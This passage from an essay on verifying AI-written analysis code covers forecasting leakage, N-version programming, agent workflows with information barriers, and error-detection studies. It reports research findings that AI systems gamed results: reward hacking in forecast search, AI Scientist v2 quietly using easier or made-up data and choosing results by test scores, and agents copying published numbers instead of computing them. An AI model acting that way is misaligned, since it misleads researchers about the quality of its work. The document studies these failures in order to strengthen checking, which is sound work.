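Here r is higher for programs with better scores, K is the number of programs so far, V is the number of visits to a program and its descendants, and N is the total number of visits. The second term raises the priority of rarely visited programs, so the search can return to an old idea when its current one stops improving.

In one of six main tests, ERA forecast Covid hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories during the 2024–25 season, for the current week and the next three. Each search produced 2,000 programs. If they were all equally good and their scores differed only by independent noise, the best would still look about 3.4 standard deviations better than average. To guard against choosing a program that was merely lucky, Aygün and colleagues selected programs on six weeks of data and tested them on later weeks that the search had not used. ERA's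 average weighted interval score (lower is better) was 26, compared with 29 for the CDC's ensemble.

However, the test leaked information from later data revisions. Aygün and colleagues acknowledged in their methods section that they used the data as they stood on 1 May 2025 for the whole season, while the teams in the CDC's ensemble had worked with the unrevised figures. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, grouped the forecasts by how much the latest figure available at the time was later revised.

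| Later change in the latest figure | Share of forecasts | ERA's WIS divided by the ensemble's |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| Over 25% | 18% | 0.69 |
| All forecasts | 100% | 0.89 |

ERA had no advantage where revisions had hardly changed the data. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week accounted for 20% of its overall lead. Bracher and Funk conclude that the leak explains virtually the whole 11% improvement. The pattern is hard to explain otherwise, though large revisions are especially common around holidays, when forecasting may be harder for other reasons. Rerunning ERA on snapshots of the data from each forecast date would measure the effect directly.

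Aygün and colleagues also report that 14 of ERA's forecasting strategies beat the ensemble. This is weaker evidence, because they compared dozens of strategies on only three forecast dates in April 2025, so some could have beaten it by luck. They also replaced missing values with zeros so that more programs would run, which can make an unreported week look like a week without admissions.

A revised version of ERA then did well in a live test. From November 2025, Google submitted weekly forecasts to the CDC, and a CDC file (2026) lists its model among the February flu forecasts. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's ensemble matched or beat the CDC's for flu, Covid and respiratory syncytial virus. Bracher and Funk note that it topped the leaderboard for all three diseases. The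 person who runs the flu and Covid leaderboards consults on Google's project, according to Google Research (2026), but Google had to submit its forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes.

The live result is good evidence that AI-written programs can forecast as well as the best human teams. It does not show that the earlier 11% improvement was real, because the new version combined several programs instead of selecting one, and rankings can change a lot between seasons.

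In their experiments, Martinson and colleagues also found that measuring errors on a logarithmic scale prevented reward hacking, in which a search raises the score without doing the task better. A 10% error counts equally in large and small states on a logarithmic scale. On the ordinary scale, it counts for 20 times as much in a state with 1,000 admissions as in one with 50, so a program can improve its score a lot by fitting a few large states.

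### AI systems that select by test score

A test set is useful only if nobody uses it to choose the model. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) checked whether two systems that carry out whole research projects, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, use the test set this way. They invented a task, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the systems could not have seen the answers in training.

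In one experiment, Luo and colleagues randomly reversed 20% or 30% of the test answers. Even a perfect model should then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest a leak. The AI Scientist v2 exceeded the limit in 5 of 20 runs and reported 100% in three of them. It had used only part of the data or made up an easier dataset, rather than looking at the test answers, and it did not always disclose this in its papers. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs.

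Another experiment tested how the systems choose which result to report. Luo and colleagues gave them sets of five completed experiments, ranked from best to worst on every measure. They then reversed the test scores but not the training and validation scores, which are meant for choosing a model. A system that ignored the test scores would have chosen the same experiments as before. Before the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 picked the best experiment 82% of the time and never the worst. Afterward, it picked the experiment with the worst training and validation scores 49% of the time. Agent Laboratory's choices also shifted, but less.

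This kind of selection inflates results even if every program is correct. If five models are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, the best of them will score about 71.7% on average on a test of 1,000 cases. The inflation is larger with thousands of models. Both systems used language models that are now old, but a better one would not necessarily solve the problem. The developers could solve it by withholding the test scores until the system has made its choice.

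Luo and colleagues also had a language model look for these faults. It was right 51% of the time when it had only the finished papers, about as good as guessing. When it also had the code and the records of each step, it was right 74% of the time overall and 80% of the time for data leakage. The researchers had planted the leaks by hand, so real ones may be harder to find.

### Accurate forecasts and policy questions

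A program can forecast perfectly and still give the wrong answer about a policy. Suppose that in fast epidemic waves, hospital admissions would double in two weeks, but the government always imposes restrictions that limit the rise to 50%. In slow waves, admissions stay level and the government does nothing. A program that forecasts a 50% rise with restrictions and no change without them will be right every time, even in a live test. But if asked what would happen in a fast wave without restrictions, it will wrongly predict that admissions would stay level.

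Suppose a minister asks what would happen if the government lifted the restrictions during a fast wave. The program forecasts no change in admissions, but they would double. If the program is read as describing cause and effect, it implies that restrictions increase admissions. No backtest can reveal this error while the government keeps following the same rule, because the data contain no fast wave without restrictions. To estimate the effect of restrictions, analysts need an experiment, a comparison of similar places that chose different policies for unrelated reasons, or well-supported assumptions about how the disease spreads.

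Aygün and colleagues likewise distinguish between improving a predictive model and reasoning about causes. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) tests the two uses separately. Its four-week forecasts for autumn 2020, when there was a national lockdown, treat future policy changes as unknown. Its other experiments evaluate projections under given policies.

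Testing a policy in simulation has the same problem. *EpiWorld* (2026) trains AI systems to choose epidemic policies and evaluates those policies in the same simulation. If the simulation overstates how much a cheap measure reduces infections, the system will learn to rely on that measure, and its policy will get an excellent score.

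## Independent versions and shared mistakes

Analysts can eventually check a forecast against what happened, but they may never be able to check an estimate of what a policy would do that way. If they also have no known answer or trusted program to compare against, they can have the same specification programmed several times and compare the results. Engineers have done this for critical systems since long before AI. In N-version programming, a system runs several versions of a program and takes a vote. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. Extra versions cost so much that only a few industries used the method, but a coding agent can now write one cheaply.

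### Why agreement seems convincing

When people write a program separately, their mistakes should be unrelated, and unrelated mistakes rarely produce the same wrong number. So if several versions agree, they are probably right.

Suppose each version has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. Three versions are then all wrong with probability 0.05³, or once in 8,000 cases. Now add a 1% chance that the specification misleads everybody, for example because it does not make clear whether the first benefit of a flood barrier arrives now or in a year. The probability becomes

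0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.0101,

which is about 80 times higher.

| Versions | All wrong, independent errors only | All wrong, with a 1% chance of a shared misreading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.95% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.25% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 1.01% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 1.00% |

A common-mode error is a mistake that several supposedly independent programs share. In this example, adding a second version gives most of the benefit. A third helps to show which version is wrong when two disagree, but adding more versions never brings the risk below 1%. Even so, if all three versions give the same answer, the chance that it is wrong is about 1.2%, compared with 6% for a single version.

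Versions can also fail together without a shared misreading, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose 90% of tasks are easy, with a 1% chance of error, and 10% are hard, with a 41% chance. The average is still 5%. But the probability that three versions are all wrong is

0.9 × 0.01³ + 0.1 × 0.41³ ≈ 0.0069,

or 55 times the figure for independent errors, even if the programmers never meet.

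Programmers working separately can also make mistakes that give the same numbers. If two programmers both number the years from zero, they will both overstate the barrier's benefits by 3%, and their results will match exactly.

### Experiments with human programmers

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes a 1984 experiment that tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After a program passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more inputs and compared its 241 outputs for each input with those of a program that had already been through several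 million tests.

Of the students' 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But several programs failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Every program had a failure rate below 1%. Even if all 27 had failed 1% of the time, with independent failures, eight would fail on the same input in fewer than one in 5,000 such experiments.

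Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble, and the answers were surprisingly similar. They also criticised two earlier experiments in which researchers had taken an output as correct whenever two versions agreed. Those researchers could not have found a common-mode error, because they never checked the cases where the versions agreed.

Nobody can test whether extremely reliable programs fail independently. If two programs each fail once in a million runs, independent failures would coincide once in a trillion runs, and no test campaign is long enough to check that. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that engineers have no sound basis for assuming independence in such systems.

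In the 1990s, Les Hatton ran nine commercial packages for processing seismic data, which geologists use to map underground rock, on the same data with the same settings. There was no trusted version to check them against, so he compared them with each other. They agreed to six significant figures at the start of the calculation but to only one by the end (Hatton 1997, *The T Experiments*). The average difference grew by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code, according to the abstract quoted in Never Work in Theory's *How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (2021). At that rate, two packages of 40,000 lines would differ by around 10%.

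After considering other explanations, Hatton attributed the differences to software faults, even though the industry had better quality control than most. He also found that the differences were not random, so an analyst could not rely on averaging the nine results to cancel them out. More encouragingly, the comparison showed that at least most of the packages had to be wrong, even though each produced plausible output.

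### Experiments with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the missile experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to 23 AI models and had each write one version in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. On a million new inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened about 115 times. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

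Majority voting still helped. The average program failed on 387 of the million inputs. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and the majority was wrong on 131 inputs on average.

The majority was never wrong in 11,844 of the groups, so to produce that average, the other 5,452 must have failed on about 416 inputs each, slightly more than a typical program on its own. Only 429 inputs made two or more programs fail, so these groups must have failed on largely the same ones. Voting removed the mistakes that only one program made, but almost none of those that programs shared. If all failures had been independent, an average group would have failed on fewer than one input in a million.

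An analyst who wants versions with fewer shared mistakes can change the AI model, the programming language or the prompt. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared these options using 12 models, five languages and three styles of prompt on 224 programming-contest problems. For each pair of programs, they compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance,

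F₁ × F₂ / T,

where F₁ and F₂ are the numbers of tests each program failed and T is the total. If one program fails 10 of 100 tests and another fails 20, we'd expect them to share two failures.

The programs shared far more than that, even when different models wrote them. Taking the majority of five versions raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the improvement possible if the versions had failed independently. With versions from a single model, the figure was below 30%. The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of language or prompt. Nogueira and colleagues also read the code and found that programs with different patterns of failure often contained the same underlying fault.

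Most data analyses probably leave more room for shared misreadings than contest problems do, because contest problems have precise specifications. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) had six models from three companies run the same analysis 480 times in total. The task was to combine records of government appointments in a Canadian province, work out who had been reappointed and estimate a regression. The estimates fell into clusters, which suggests that the models tended to take a few distinct approaches, particularly to preparing the data.

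When the AI-written code gave a different reappointment rate from a human analyst's, the AI's rate was almost always lower. If the human was right, averaging all 480 runs would also give too low a rate. Cui and Alexander point out that a different result is not necessarily wrong, since the instructions left some choices open. They recommend many runs, with models from at least two companies.

### Rewriting an analysis in another language

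Scott Cunningham, an economist at Baylor University, argues in *Claude Code 24* that an AI agent should write the whole analysis in Stata, R and Python and compare the results digit by digit. He treats the agent's coding mistakes as random slips that are independent across languages. If they are, the probability that all three versions are wrong is the product of three small error rates. He limits this method to calculations without random numbers, because the languages generate different random sequences.

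His example is a Stata command meant to replace every value above 10 with 10. Stata treats a missing value as larger than any number, so the command also turns missing values into 10. The equivalent code in R or Python would leave them missing, so the results would differ. The flood barrier bug might be found the same way, because Python numbers the items in a list from zero and R numbers them from one. But if the agent reads the specification as putting the first benefit in the present, it will probably program that in all three languages. Cunningham's independence assumption is reasonable for slips that come from a language's own rules. It is much less reasonable for misunderstandings, and the results of Nogueira and colleagues suggest that a second model would help more than a second language.

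Cunningham also tried the method on existing software in *Six Packages, One Estimator* (2026). He had Claude Code run six packages that implement the same popular method for estimating the effect of a policy that places adopt at different times. This estimator compares changes in places that have adopted the policy with changes in places that have not yet adopted it. It gives more weight to comparison places that resemble the adopters in characteristics such as population and income. The data covered mental health centres and homicide rates in Brazilian municipalities. Claude Code wrote 96 scripts, one for each combination of the six packages and 16 sets of characteristics.

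One package gave unusable results in most cases. The table shows the estimated effect on the homicide rate from the other five.

| Characteristics included | did (R) | ddml (R) | differences (Python) | csdid (Stata) | csdid2 (Stata) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Population trend | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 1.15 | 0.47 |
| Population trend and two others | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
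| Three economic ones, no population trend | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The problem came from the population trend, whose values were around 10 billion, while the rural share of the population was around 0.4. A computer stores about 16 significant digits of each number, so when a package combined such numbers in the same equations, rounding could destroy the information in the small ones. The package checked for this and abandoned the calculation, but for nine of the 16 sets it then reported an effect of exactly zero without a warning. After Cunningham rescaled all the characteristics, the estimates for those nine sets were between 0.49 and 0.72.

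Rescaling did not make the packages agree. The population trend also made a few municipalities so unusual that their characteristics almost determined whether they had adopted the policy, and the packages handle such cases differently. Of the six packages, the two in Stata use a different variant of the method by default, so part of the disagreement comes from an unstated modelling choice. That doesn't explain all of it, because those two packages gave 1.15 and 0.47 with only the population trend included.

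The table also shows that comparing two versions can mislead. An analyst who included only the population trend and ran ddml and csdid2 would have got 0.45 and 0.47 and probably stopped checking. With two more characteristics, did and differences roughly agree with each other, while csdid and csdid2 roughly agree on estimates about 50% higher. Comparing the packages without any characteristics, the natural first test, would not have revealed this disagreement.

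A reader commenting on *He fit the same statistical models with three different software* (2026), a blog post about Cunningham's results, pointed out that none of these differences was the AI system's mistake. Because a mismatch may not be a coding mistake, *Referee 2*, Cunningham's set of instructions for an AI auditor, has the agent sort each one into differences between packages, coding mistakes and rounding. The agent must then test its explanation, for example by making both programs treat missing values the same way and running them again. The instructions also require a new session for the audit, because an agent that wrote the code in the same session tends to defend its choices.

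### Tests that the agent can see

A program and its tests are also two versions of the same specification, and they stop being independent if one writer can see the other's work. An agent can make any program pass if it can edit the tests, and it may still fit the program to the tests if it can only read them.

Suppose 80 of 100 programs are right, and 18 of the 20 wrong ones fail the tests. If the agent never sees the tests, 82 programs pass and two of those (2.4%) are wrong. Suppose instead that the agent sees why the 18 failed and rewrites them until they pass. If it properly repairs 12 and gets the other six through without removing the real fault, all 100 programs pass and eight are wrong. Repairs in Necula's experiment left a similar share of programs silently wrong.

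The feedback is worthwhile because 92 programs are now right instead of 80. But every program now passes, so passing is weaker evidence that a program is right. An analyst can get more correct programs and keep the stronger evidence by giving the agent one set of tests to work with and holding back another for the end. If the program fails the second set and the agent learns the details, the analyst needs new tests for the next attempt.

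### Separate builder, simulator and tester

An information barrier is a rule that keeps the writer of the code and the writer of the tests from seeing each other's material. *StatsClaw* (Qin and Xu, 2026) builds such barriers into a set of instructions for Claude Code. One agent, the planner, reads the source material, such as a paper with the formulas, and writes a separate document for each of three other agents. The builder gets a description of the algorithm and writes the code. The simulator gets a description of the data to generate, including the true parameter values. The tester gets a list of expected results and tolerances. None of the three sees the others' instructions, so the builder cannot write the right answers into the code, and the simulator cannot choose data that suit the algorithm.

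Qin and Xu demonstrate this with probit regression, a standard model for outcomes that either happen or don't. In their example, the probability of the outcome is

Φ(β₀ + β₁x),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They supplied a four-page specification and about 50 words of instructions, and asked for three ways of estimating β₀ and β₁: maximum likelihood and two Bayesian samplers. The simulator set the true values to −1 and 0.5 and generated 500 datasets at each of four sample sizes, which made 6,000 estimates in all. The tester compared the maximum likelihood results with R's own probit function and required agreement within one millionth. The package passed every check.

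The check on maximum likelihood was strict, but the checks on the samplers were looser. With at least 500 observations, a sampler's estimate only had to be within 0.1 of the maximum likelihood estimate. The standard error of β₁ is about 0.075 with 500 observations, so a sampler could have been off by more than one standard error and still passed. The specification also accepted any coverage between 90% and 99% for a 95% interval.

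The planner is the weak point in StatsClaw because it writes the instructions for the other agents. In the earlier example, a prior's variance was entered as a standard deviation. Two people working from the original specification might not both make that mistake, but the builder and simulator work from the planner's instructions instead. If the planner misreads the specification, both receive the same wrong number, and the barrier between them does not help catch the error.

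Researchers met this problem in the 1980s. Knight and Leveson describe an experiment in which programmers worked from specifications in three languages, but one person had written all three, so only the wording was independent. In another project, two specifications came from independent sources, and the researchers compared them mathematically before anyone wrote code. A modern equivalent would be a second planner, running on another company's model, that writes the tester's instructions from the original source.

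Qin and Xu rely on the user instead. Before any coding starts, the planner must restate every formula and assumption in a document that the user can review. This is the right point for a human check, but it works only if the user knows the method well enough to notice a subtle mistake. Qin and Xu acknowledge that an error the model makes confidently throughout could go undetected.

Other parts of the design also weaken the independence. All the agents run in a single Claude Code session, and in the study by Nogueira and colleagues, versions from one model gained the least from voting. When a test fails, the builder receives the details and tries again, up to three times, so it learns what the tests contain.

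The evidence that the barriers help comes from three statistical packages that Qin and Xu maintain. They did not compare the results with those of an ordinary agent doing the same work, so the number of errors the barriers prevented is unknown. Their main example is a translation of one package from R to Python. The code passed all 34 tests, but when the user asked for a quality check, another agent found six bugs. In one, a clear silent error, users who asked for bootstrap standard errors (which come from resampling the data) got standard errors from a different formula.

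Qin and Xu call this their strongest evidence for dividing people's coding and checking roles among agents. But the tests had missed all six bugs, and the agent that found them is one of the few that can see everything. The example is better evidence for having someone compare the code with the specification than for restricting what the tester can see.

A second example supports the barriers more directly. In another package, the tester expected that adjusting for differences between groups would reduce the error by more than 5%, but the error did not change. The builder investigated and found that the code was right and that no improvement was possible with those data. Every unit appeared in every period and stayed in its group, so the adjustment for individual units had already removed the group differences. An agent that had written both the code and the test might have changed the test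 without asking why it failed.

### Rebuilding published results without seeing them

Kohler and colleagues ran a larger test of working behind a barrier by having agents reanalyse 48 social science papers. An AI model first read each paper, described its methods without giving any results, and made copies of its tables with the numbers removed. The agents then received the description, the empty tables and the original data, and had to write their own code to fill in the tables.

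The barrier was necessary because, in early versions of the experiment, agents that could see the published results often copied them. In the final version, the paper and the original code were still on the same computer, but the agents were told not to open them or look for them online. Kohler and colleagues therefore searched the records of each run for forbidden files and web addresses, and had another model review the records. They also checked whether each program calculated its results from the data or simply contained the numbers. If they found a leak, they ran the analysis again.

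No such rule can remove what a model learned in training, which may include the paper itself. To check for this, Kohler and colleagues also tried five papers published before the models' training data ended and five published after.

A match in this experiment is stronger evidence than a match between two programs written by the same agent. People wrote the original code, mostly in Stata or R, and the agents wrote theirs in Python from a written description. A mistake in the original code is therefore unlikely to reappear in the new version, unless the paper describes it as part of its method.

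Kohler and colleagues also traced the mismatches to their causes. The model that wrote the descriptions, whose role was much like that of StatsClaw's planner, sometimes left out a detail that the agents needed. Agents also misinterpreted or ignored some instructions. But most of the errors arose because the papers did not describe their methods fully. Rerunning the original code would not have exposed those gaps, because the code already contains the choices that the papers leave out.

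## What human and AI reviewers catch

When two programs disagree, someone has to read the code to find out why. Reading can also reveal an error that every version and every test shares. Software engineers call a systematic, line-by-line reading a code inspection.

### Tracing results to their sources

An inspection can start from the results, since a mistake in a line that no result depends on does no harm. In the hospital model, the reviewer begins with the line that calculates the projected cost and traces each quantity in it back through the code to a cell in the input data or an equation or assumption in the specification. At each step, the reviewer compares the code with the equation, including the units and the first and last item of every loop. This exposes the bug that passed all the property tests, in which the loop starts and ends a day too early.

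Tracing backwards can't reveal a missing calculation. If the programmer forgot to include deaths, every remaining line might look fine, so the reviewer also has to go through the specification and find the code for each sentence. In one of the reanalyses by Kohler and colleagues, an agent was meant to estimate how much of a treatment's effect passed through an intermediate variable. It took the difference between two coefficients and left out two calculations that were in the original code. A reader without the original method could easily have missed this.

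### How many errors people find

*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) cites nine experiments in which over 1,000 participants inspected spreadsheets. On average, participants found 60% of the errors. Panko gives a rate of 20% to 40% for people working alone to inspect software.

Detection rates vary widely by kind of error. In 2004 Warren Anderson planted 15 errors in a spreadsheet and asked 65 people, who averaged almost seven years of spreadsheet experience, to look for them. He also ran 11 automatic checking tools on the spreadsheet. The table gives some of his results, as reported in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010).

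| Planted error | Found by people | Found by tools |
|---|---|---|
| Formula omits a variable | 58% | 18% |
| Operations in the wrong order | 57% | 9% |
| Incomplete range | 52% | 55% |
| Formula adds instead of multiplying | 38% | 55% |
| Typing error in the data | 32% | 0% |
| Formula sums values it should not | 17% | 0% |
| Number stored as text | 15% | 82% |
| All 15 errors | 37% | 27% |

Reinhart and Rogoff's slip was an incomplete range, which only about half of these people noticed even though they were looking for errors.

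Aurigemma and Panko tested people on errors that nobody had planted. Students had built spreadsheets to forecast a company's income, and 44 of these contained a total of 97 errors. Other students found 54 of the errors, or 56%, so the detection rates from studies with planted errors seem roughly right for human reviewers.

Teams find more errors than individuals, but not as many as one might hope. Three people who each found 60% of the errors independently would together find 94%. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) reports that teams find up to 80%, with almost all of the improvement in the errors that individuals find hardest to detect. The gap suggests that people tend to miss the same errors. Experience may not help much. In a 1993 experiment that Panko describes, more experienced people worked faster but found no more errors.

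### Teams with and without AI

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, tested whether AI helps people check published social science. In 2024 they randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from one of 12 articles, look for coding errors and propose two robustness checks, which are extra analyses that test whether a result holds up. The organisers already knew of errors in every article but had not made them public.

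Human-only teams could not use AI, while AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT and could not read the article, code or data themselves. A major error was one that could affect the article's claims, such as a mistake in the outcome variable.

| Average result | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
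| Minutes needed to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams that proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference in how many major errors human-only and AI-assisted teams found, but it could explain the differences in minor errors. Human-only teams that used the statistics program Stata found significantly more major errors than any other group.

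All three groups missed most of the errors. The average team missed 85% of those known to the organisers, a much worse result than in the spreadsheet experiments. A published article usually comes with far more code than a test spreadsheet, and the teams had two other tasks to finish the same day. They also had little incentive to keep searching, because everyone became a co-author however well their team did.

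These results are for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and they are weak evidence about current coding agents, which run the code themselves. The articles' code was in Stata or R, but ChatGPT's built-in tool ran Python, so teams often had to copy code and error messages between ChatGPT and their statistical software.

### What newer agents can check

Agents have since become much better at rerunning other people's code. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) introduced SocSci-Repro-Bench, with 221 tasks based on the data and code of 54 papers. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right, including every task for 78% of the papers. Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1% of the tasks right. Much of the gap arose because Codex could not always get old code to run. These results are not directly comparable with the AI-led teams'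 37%, since the papers and tasks differed, but the improvement is clearly large.

Ten of the tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and the right answer was to point this out. Both agents always did so when they had only the data and code. When they also had the published paper, Claude Code gave the wrong answer in 11 of 30 attempts and Codex in 3 of 30, usually by taking a number from the paper. When the prompt also told them to prefer results close to the published ones, Claude Code was wrong in 9 attempts and Codex in 12. An agent that checks a result should therefore not see that result beforehand, which is why Kohler and colleagues hid the published results from their agents.

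Xu and Yang (2026), in *Scaling Reproducibility*, applied an AI-assisted workflow to 384 papers from three political science journals. Claude chooses each next step, but ordinary programs do all the calculations. The workflow could obtain the data and run the code for 251 papers, and for 237 of these it matched every coefficient in the main regression tables, after rounding to the published number of decimals. Processing one paper took less than four minutes.

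Reinhart and Rogoff's faulty spreadsheet would have passed this test. Xu and Yang's workflow also fixed coding errors in ten studies and still counted those studies as fully reproducible, so anyone looking for errors should read the list of repairs as well as the verdicts.

There is less evidence on how well newer AI systems find errors in code that runs. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compares AI and human reviews of time-series analyses. The AI reviewers reported problems that the human reviewers had not raised, including bugs that silently corrupted calculations, mistakes in preparing the data, and typed-in results that did not match the code's output. But they raised few of the points the humans had made. Giving the AI reviewers detailed instructions on the statistical method shifted their attention from the code towards the method, so one AI review with one set of instructions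 probably isn't enough.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes another study, in which an agent tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 computational physics papers and raised substantive concerns about roughly two fifths of the papers. Many of them may contain errors, the agent may raise too many concerns, or both.

### False alarms and harmful repairs

Even a fairly careful reviewer can raise mostly false alarms, because most lines of code are correct. Suppose 10 of a program's 1,000 lines are wrong. A reviewer who finds six of them and wrongly flags 2% of the correct lines will flag about 26 lines, about 20 of them false alarms.

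False alarms waste time, and they do more damage if an agent acts on them. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, repeatedly asked two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B, to fix any bugs in C++ programs from programming contests. The models received only the current program, without tests, a description of the problem or a record of earlier changes.

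When Gemini could rewrite the whole program, each round repaired about 10% of the wrong programs but damaged about 17% of the correct ones. At these rates, if 80 of 100 programs are right at the start, one round repairs two and damages 13, which leaves 69. If p is the share of programs that are right, a round helps only if

(1 − p) × 0.101 > p × 0.165,

which means p must be below 38%. When Gemini could make only one change at a time, it did worse, repairing about 2% of the wrong programs and damaging 29% of the correct ones.

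The models often made a change, undid it in the next round and then made it again. In one case, Gemini changed a length from l − k + 1 to l − k, even though its explanation supported the original formula. In the next round it changed the formula back, again with a plausible explanation.

Wang-Lin and colleagues could also make Qwen more or less inclined to edit by adjusting its internal activity. When they made it less inclined, it left every correct program alone but repaired none of the wrong ones. Larger models with access to tests would probably do much better, and Wang-Lin and colleagues recommend checking this.

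Gemini argued both sides of the question, and a failing example would have settled it. A failing example is an input for which the code gives the wrong output, together with the right output and the reason it is right. The one-day hand calculation for the hospital model is one, and anyone can run it in seconds. The repaired program must pass it, and rerunning the older tests shows whether the repair broke something else.

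The right output has to come from the specification. A reviewer who has misread the specification can easily write an example that correct code fails, and the agent will then introduce an error by changing the code to pass it. Some real errors have no simple failing example, perhaps because they appear only in confidential data or as a small bias over thousands of runs. In that case the reviewer should quote the sentence in the specification that the code violates, and the analyst should treat the report as unconfirmed but not dismiss it.

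### Measuring tests and reviewers with planted errors

When a review finds nothing, the code may be correct or the review may be poor. Planting errors in the code helps to distinguish the two.

Mutation testing measures how well automatic tests catch errors. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. The tests catch a changed copy, called a mutant, if at least one test fails. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests catch.

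One line in the flood barrier program divides a benefit by 1.03 to the power t. The table shows what four mutants of that line return for two possible tests, in millions of euros.

| Change to the code | 103 million due in one year | 106.09 million due in two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| 1.03 becomes 1.04 | 99.0 | 98.1 |
| t becomes t − 1 | 103 | 103 |
| Dividing becomes multiplying | 106.1 | 112.6 |
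| 1.03 to the power t becomes 1.03 times t | 100 | 51.5 |

The one-year test catches three of the four mutants. It misses the last because 1.03 to the power 1 equals 1.03 times 1, and this miss shows why the two-year test is needed. The score also depends on the tolerance. If the one-year test accepted a difference of 5%, it would catch only one mutant.

Some mutants behave exactly like the original program. If t is a whole number, "t greater than 0" and "t at least 1" are equivalent, so no test can tell them apart, and somebody has to remove such mutants from the count. A perfect score also doesn't show that the program is right. If the program and its tests both wrongly number the years from zero, the tests might catch every mutant and still accept the original bug.

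An analyst can test a reviewer by planting errors in the code. In 1972 Harlan Mills proposed using planted errors to estimate how many real ones a program contains. If a reviewer finds 8 of 10 planted errors and also 12 real ones, the 12 are presumably about 80% of the real errors, so the program should contain about 15, with about three still to be found. The analyst has to plant the errors in a copy so that none end up in the final program.

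This method works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Aurigemma and Panko explain that people tend to plant simple errors, and that the method has worked for errors that are easy to find but not for difficult ones. If the 12 real errors that the reviewer found in the example are only half of the total, another 12 remain instead of three.

Testing automatic checkers on planted errors can make them look better than they are. In a 2001 test with 17 planted errors, three of four spreadsheet checkers scored between 65% and 84%. Aurigemma and Panko tried two other checkers on the 97 errors that students had made naturally and found them almost useless. This was despite generous scoring, since the people scoring the checkers knew where the errors were and decided doubtful cases in the software's favor.

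### Estimating the errors nobody found

Two reviewers who work separately can estimate the number of remaining errors without planting any. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 12 errors. If that reviewer also found half of all the errors, there must be about 20:

total ≈ 12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, so about four remain. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count fish in a lake. With such small numbers, the estimate has a standard error of about three, so there could easily be no errors left, or ten.

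The calculation assumes that an error found by one reviewer is no more or less likely to be found by the other. If the program also contained ten errors that neither reviewer could have noticed, perhaps because both misread the specification in the same way, their lists would not change. The estimate would still be four remaining errors, but the true number would be 14.

The estimate is also too low if some errors are merely harder to find. Imagine 15 easy errors that each reviewer has a 70% chance of finding, and 15 hard ones with a 10% chance. On average each reviewer finds 12 errors and they share 7.5. The formula gives

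12 × 12 / 7.5 ≈ 19,

although there are 30. The reviewers have found 16 or 17 between them, so they would expect two or three more when there are really 13 or 14. The easy errors make the lists overlap, and the overlap makes the reviewers look more thorough than they are.

Two runs of the same AI model are a poor choice for this reason. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a panel of nine AI judges whose mistakes overlapped so much that it was worth about two independent votes. A person and an AI system may be a better pair, but the estimate can be too high. If the AI system mostly checks the code and the person mostly checks the statistical method, their lists will hardly overlap, even if few errors remain.

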